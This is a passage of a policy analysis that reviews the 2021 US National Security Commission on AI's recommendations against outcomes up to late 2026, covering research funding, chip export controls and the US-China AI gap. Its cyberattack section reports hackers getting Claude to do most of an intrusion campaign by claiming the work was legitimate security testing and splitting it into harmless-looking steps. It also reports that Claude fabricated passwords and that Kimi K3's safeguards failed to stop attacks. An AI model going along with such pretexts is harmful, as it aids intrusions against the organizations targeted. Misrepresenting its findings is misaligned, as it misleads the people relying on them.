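**The National Technology Foundation** was to be an independent agency alongside NSF, with a budget that rose to $20 billion a year by 2026. It would take more risks than NSF does and carry ideas from the laboratory toward the market, a mission for which the commissioners thought NSF unsuited. They warned that it should not take money from existing agencies. Congress did not create it. Instead, NSF set up a directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships with that mission in March 2022, and the CHIPS and Science Act wrote the directorate into law that August. The act authorized about $20 billion for it over five years, about a fifth of the annual amount the Commission wanted. Its actual budget stayed well below $1 billion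 a year, a few percent of the Commission's target.

**The AI research institutes** did better. Each institute is a group of universities that receives about $20 million over five years to work on one theme, such as AI for farming or physics. When the Commission reported, NSF had funded seven and planned eight more. The Commission wanted another 30, for a total of 45, at an extra cost of $200 million a year from 2022 to 2024. By May 2023 there were 25, and NSF has added only a few since.

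NITRD's figures show why the expansion slowed. Total funding for the NSF-led institutes was $77.9 million in 2022, $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in the budget enacted for 2024. The three-year total of $265 million covered both old and new institutes, while the Commission wanted $600 million for new ones alone.

The National AI Research Resource was meant to give university researchers computing power and data that only large companies could otherwise afford. The Commission asked for too little money, expecting $30 million a year to be enough to start, with private partners adding more. In January 2023, the task force Congress had set up to design the resource estimated that it would cost about $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $400 million a year. NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 with help from other agencies and donated computing time and software from companies.

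The pilot delivered part of the idea quickly, and not having to secure the full funding first probably helped. But donated computing leaves the researchers who need it dependent on the companies whose dominance the resource was supposed to offset.

### Whether private investment made the target obsolete

The shortfall in government funding may not matter, because companies spent the money instead. American companies attracted about $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. That was around 35 times the government's funding for non-defense AI research that year. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft forecast that they would together spend roughly $650 billion that year on data centers and other equipment, most of it for AI. The Commission's $32 billion would be about 5% of that.

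These figures measure different things. Spending on data centers isn't research, and much of the investment in AI companies pays for sales staff and customers' computing. Still, if the Commission's aim was simply for the United States to put enormous resources into AI, the country did so without the $32 billion in government research funding.

The commissioners had already considered a version of this objection. They cited an estimate that five American companies spent $80.5 billion on AI research and development in 2018, about 80 times their federal baseline. They still asked for $32 billion because they thought public and private money paid for different things. A company has little reason to fund research that mostly benefits its competitors or the public. It also hires trained researchers without paying the full cost of training them. The Trump administration accepts the principle, at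 least in words, as NITRD describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments".

If public and private research complement each other, the private boom can make public funding more valuable. Better-funded companies can hire away more professors, and frontier experiments have become too expensive for most universities, so the problem the Commission described in 2021 has probably got worse in both respects.

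But companies now fund some of the research that the commissioners listed as neglected. Learning without labeled data is the basis of commercial language models, and companies are competing to build more general and more autonomous AI. Public money for those subjects would add little to what companies already spend. The case for public funding is much stronger for independent testing, privacy, basic science that companies can't easily sell, and computers that outsiders can use to check companies' claims.

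So the private boom weakens the case for $32 billion, but it doesn't justify spending only $3 billion. A bottom-up target would start with the good proposals that agencies turn down and the computing that academic researchers lack. Based on the Commission's evidence and the later estimate for shared computing, that might have meant about $1 billion more a year at first. Congress could have afforded that even under the spending caps, and a request of that size would have been much harder to dismiss.

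## Whether the warnings about China and AI-enabled threats came true

China had not overtaken the United States in AI by December 2026, though the Commission's decade had a little over four years left. The best American models were still some months ahead of China's, but China had the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and was far ahead in installing factory robots. Criminals and governments were using AI for cyberattacks and influence campaigns, as the Commission had warned, although few of the publicly known campaigns had much effect.

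### The wording of the warnings

The warnings about China covered both its standing in AI and its goals, though people often quote them as one claim. Schmidt and Work described China in 2021 as "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". They also took seriously its "ambition" to pass the United States within a decade. China's government had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

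In the executive summary, the NSCAI commissioners wrote that China "possesses the might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader "in the next decade if current trends do not change". They also warned that the US armed forces' technical advantage "could be lost within the next decade if they do not accelerate" their adoption of AI. They called the AI-enabled attacks seen by then "the tip of the iceberg".

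The claim about 2021 was defensible. China had just passed the United States in share of AI journal citations, according to Stanford University's AI Index that year, and Chinese companies were strong in face recognition. But neither turned out to matter as much as large language models, where China was well behind. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to the research group Epoch AI.

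### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. The Commission had asked for controls on the machines, coordinated with allies, so the ban on chips went beyond its main request. The Commission's influence came partly through Jason Matheny, who had been one of its 15 members. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites WIRED reporting that traces the controls to a handful of officials, including Matheny.

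The first rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, designed the H800 for China. It computed as fast as the restricted chips but had slower connections, so the rules did not cover it. The government closed this gap in October 2023.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly as good at reasoning as OpenAI's best public model of a few months earlier. The release wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). DeepSeek had trained the model underneath R1 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. R1 was therefore a good test of only the first version of the export controls, although many people concluded from it that the controls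 had failed.

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds.

The government then turned to rented computing, which had let Chinese labs use Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a license if they are in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Moonshot AI, one of China's leading labs, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access to these chips entirely, according to unnamed sources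 cited by The Business Times. The rule is too new to have had a measurable effect.

### Two generations ahead

The Commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to have several sources of them at home.

When the report came out, Work said in remarks reproduced by WestExec that the United States was "110 miles away from going two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind". He meant that the country's lead depended on Taiwan, where TSMC made most of the world's best chips.

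The lead over China in chip manufacturing has held. A chip generation is a new manufacturing process that fits more transistors into the same area. TSMC has introduced three since 2020, sold as 5, 3 and 2 nanometers. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, was making 7-nanometer chips in 2023 and something close to 5 nanometers by the end of 2025, leaving it two or three generations behind. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2024) estimated the lag at about five years and quoted the chip analyst Dan Hutcheson, who said that Chinese companies had also been two generations behind five and ten years earlier. The Commission's goal was therefore, in effect, to maintain a gap that was already stable.

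The US supply of domestically made chips has improved. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories, slightly more than the "perhaps $35 billion" Schmidt and Work had suggested. TSMC was making advanced chips in Arizona by early 2025, and Intel began production there with its newest process later that year. But TSMC still introduces its best processes in Taiwan, and a blockade of the island would cut off most of the world's leading chips.

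China's main problem is making enough chips. Export controls keep the chipmaker SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, so it has to expose each layer several times with older machines. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Even so, Chinese companies made about 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee by Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution (Chan, 2026). Nvidia had held at least 90% of that market before 2023. Chan expects single Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's. Huawei compensates by wiring many of them together, which uses more electricity. China is better able to supply that electricity, having added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 alone.

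Chan thinks the controls are slowing Chinese AI now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. He is probably right about both, though China set out in 2014 to lead the chip industry, long before the controls made that plan more urgent.

### The gap between the best models

Estimates of the American lead range from about 3% to about nine months, and the units explain much of the disagreement.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index to measure how far behind Chinese models are in time. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, did the same for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested. Others, including Stanford's AI Index (as reported by Futurism) and Bloomberg's research arm, compare scores at a single moment. Bloomberg's figures appear in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The latest percentage is in *China narrowing AI gap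 with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily.

| Period | Estimate | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| October 2026 | China Daily | About 3% |

The percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers and the models are rated from those votes, much as chess players are rated from their games. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so 2.7% means little by itself. If the top model is rated about 1,500, its lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer it to the best Chinese model about 56% of the time. That preference is real but modest, and it is weak evidence of which model could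 finish a hard job.

The choice of test matters just as much. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems, but on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was about two months behind the American frontier, compared with eight months on CAISI's tests. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight, even though CAISI works for the US government, which is competing with China. It chose its tests before it saw the results, and developers can't easily train for tests they haven't seen.

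Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the most serious challenge yet. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, as reported in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*, noting that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

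*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports Mowshowitz on at least one skill. The British and American testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and asked them to write attacks that exploited them. The leading American models were able to run any code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The gap has still narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, The Decoder reported. The gap may now be widening again. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on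 a stronger model's answers. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is four to nine months. All of these comparisons use public models, so they leave out any that companies on either side have not released.

Catching up is also easier than overtaking, because distillation helps a lab approach the model it is copying but can't take it far past that model. Chan says that distillation explains only part of China's progress and that Chinese labs have published real innovations, especially in getting more out of limited computing power. Those innovations are better evidence that China could eventually lead than any ranking is.

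### Other ways to compare the two countries

China clearly leads in open-weight models. In July 2026, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were the only open-weight models to score above 50 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Counterpoint Research. The best one from outside China, made by Nvidia, scored 38. This is partly because American companies choose to keep their best models closed and charge for them. China also has dozens of strong labs to America's three at the frontier, by Gul's count, so its position depends less on any one company.

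The United States is far ahead in computing power. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

China is gaining on the United States in AI talent. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47% of leading AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. The Commission had warned that the United States could lose the competition for talent without immigration reform, and Congress has not passed the reforms the Commission proposed.

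There is no good single measure of adoption. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb relies heavily on an Alibaba model for customer service. American companies earn much more from their models than Chinese companies do. Downloads and revenue are both poor measures of how much AI has changed the work of a hospital or a factory.

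China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total and nearly nine times as many as the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies lead in self-driving cars and have some of the best software for controlling robots, but Chan doubts they can match China's production.

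Military use of AI is the hardest area to compare. The United States has used AI in combat, in Venezuela and Iran. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can judge its military AI only from exercises, contracts and official writings. Public evidence does not show that the American military has lost its technical edge, but it also cannot reliably show how much of that edge is left.

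### Cyberattacks and influence campaigns

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing and split the attack into harmless-looking steps. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret.

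Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and it published few details that outsiders could check. But both describe AI letting small groups do work that used to need a skilled team, which fits the Commission's warning well.

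A company can ban attackers from using a closed model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten tries, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, badly protected organizations.

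AI also helps defenders. The commissioners thought defenders would need it, and R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber official, thinks they may benefit more than attackers because so much existing software has many security flaws and no skilled people maintaining it.

The influence campaigns have been less impressive. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two of them, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. AI made the writing easier in both cases, but the operators still had to find an audience. The Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments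 on social media seem to have drawn little attention.

### Whether the warning helped

The Commission deserves some credit for the chip policies and much less for the American lead as a whole. Its defenders can argue that the warning worked, since Washington restricted chip exports, Congress paid for chip factories, and China is still behind. Chan agrees that the controls have made it harder for Chinese labs to train large models. But most of the other changes the Commission wanted from the government came late or not at all, and it did not cause the private investment boom, which was the largest change since 2021.

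A second view is that the Commission exaggerated. Jeffrey Ding, the Stanford researcher who had seen an enduring American lead, has been right about the lead so far, though the argument looked stronger in 2023 than after DeepSeek and Kimi K3. Schmidt's own estimates show how uncertain the size of the lead was. In May 2024 he told CNBC that the United States was two or three years ahead, and that December he told ABC News that China had caught up in the previous six months. The technology had not moved that far in seven months, so at least one of those estimates must have been badly wrong.

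Chan objects that there is no single race. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), he describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can. American labs are spending enormous sums to reach it, while China's government mostly wants cheap, useful AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Its main plan for this, AI Plus, doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer.

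Schmidt has moved some way toward this view. In 2025 he still saw a contest with China but had changed his mind about how to win it. That March he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposes a crash government program to build superhuman AI because rivals might sabotage it. In August he and Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI could leave the United States behind China in using the AI that already exists.

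Chan's distinction is useful, but the model gap still matters because better models also improve factory software and cyberweapons. China could also change its priorities, and its latest five-year plan already refers to exploring paths to general AI.

Other critics think the language of a race did harm. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* compared the Final Report to Cold War thinking and predicted that money for medicine and the climate would go to weapons. Transformer's article calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" and shows how companies used it. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Edelman asks whether American restrictions gave China's economic nationalists the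 upper hand and so helped create the rival Washington feared, but he admits "we may never know".

There is strong evidence that companies exploited the race, but the evidence that it blocked cooperation is weaker and consists largely of interviews. One was about a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai who said that American talk of "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. The Commission had urged Washington to seek a Chinese commitment that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. The two governments can evidently agree on one of AI's worst risks while competing over the technology, although a single sentence on nuclear weapons is a small result for almost six years.
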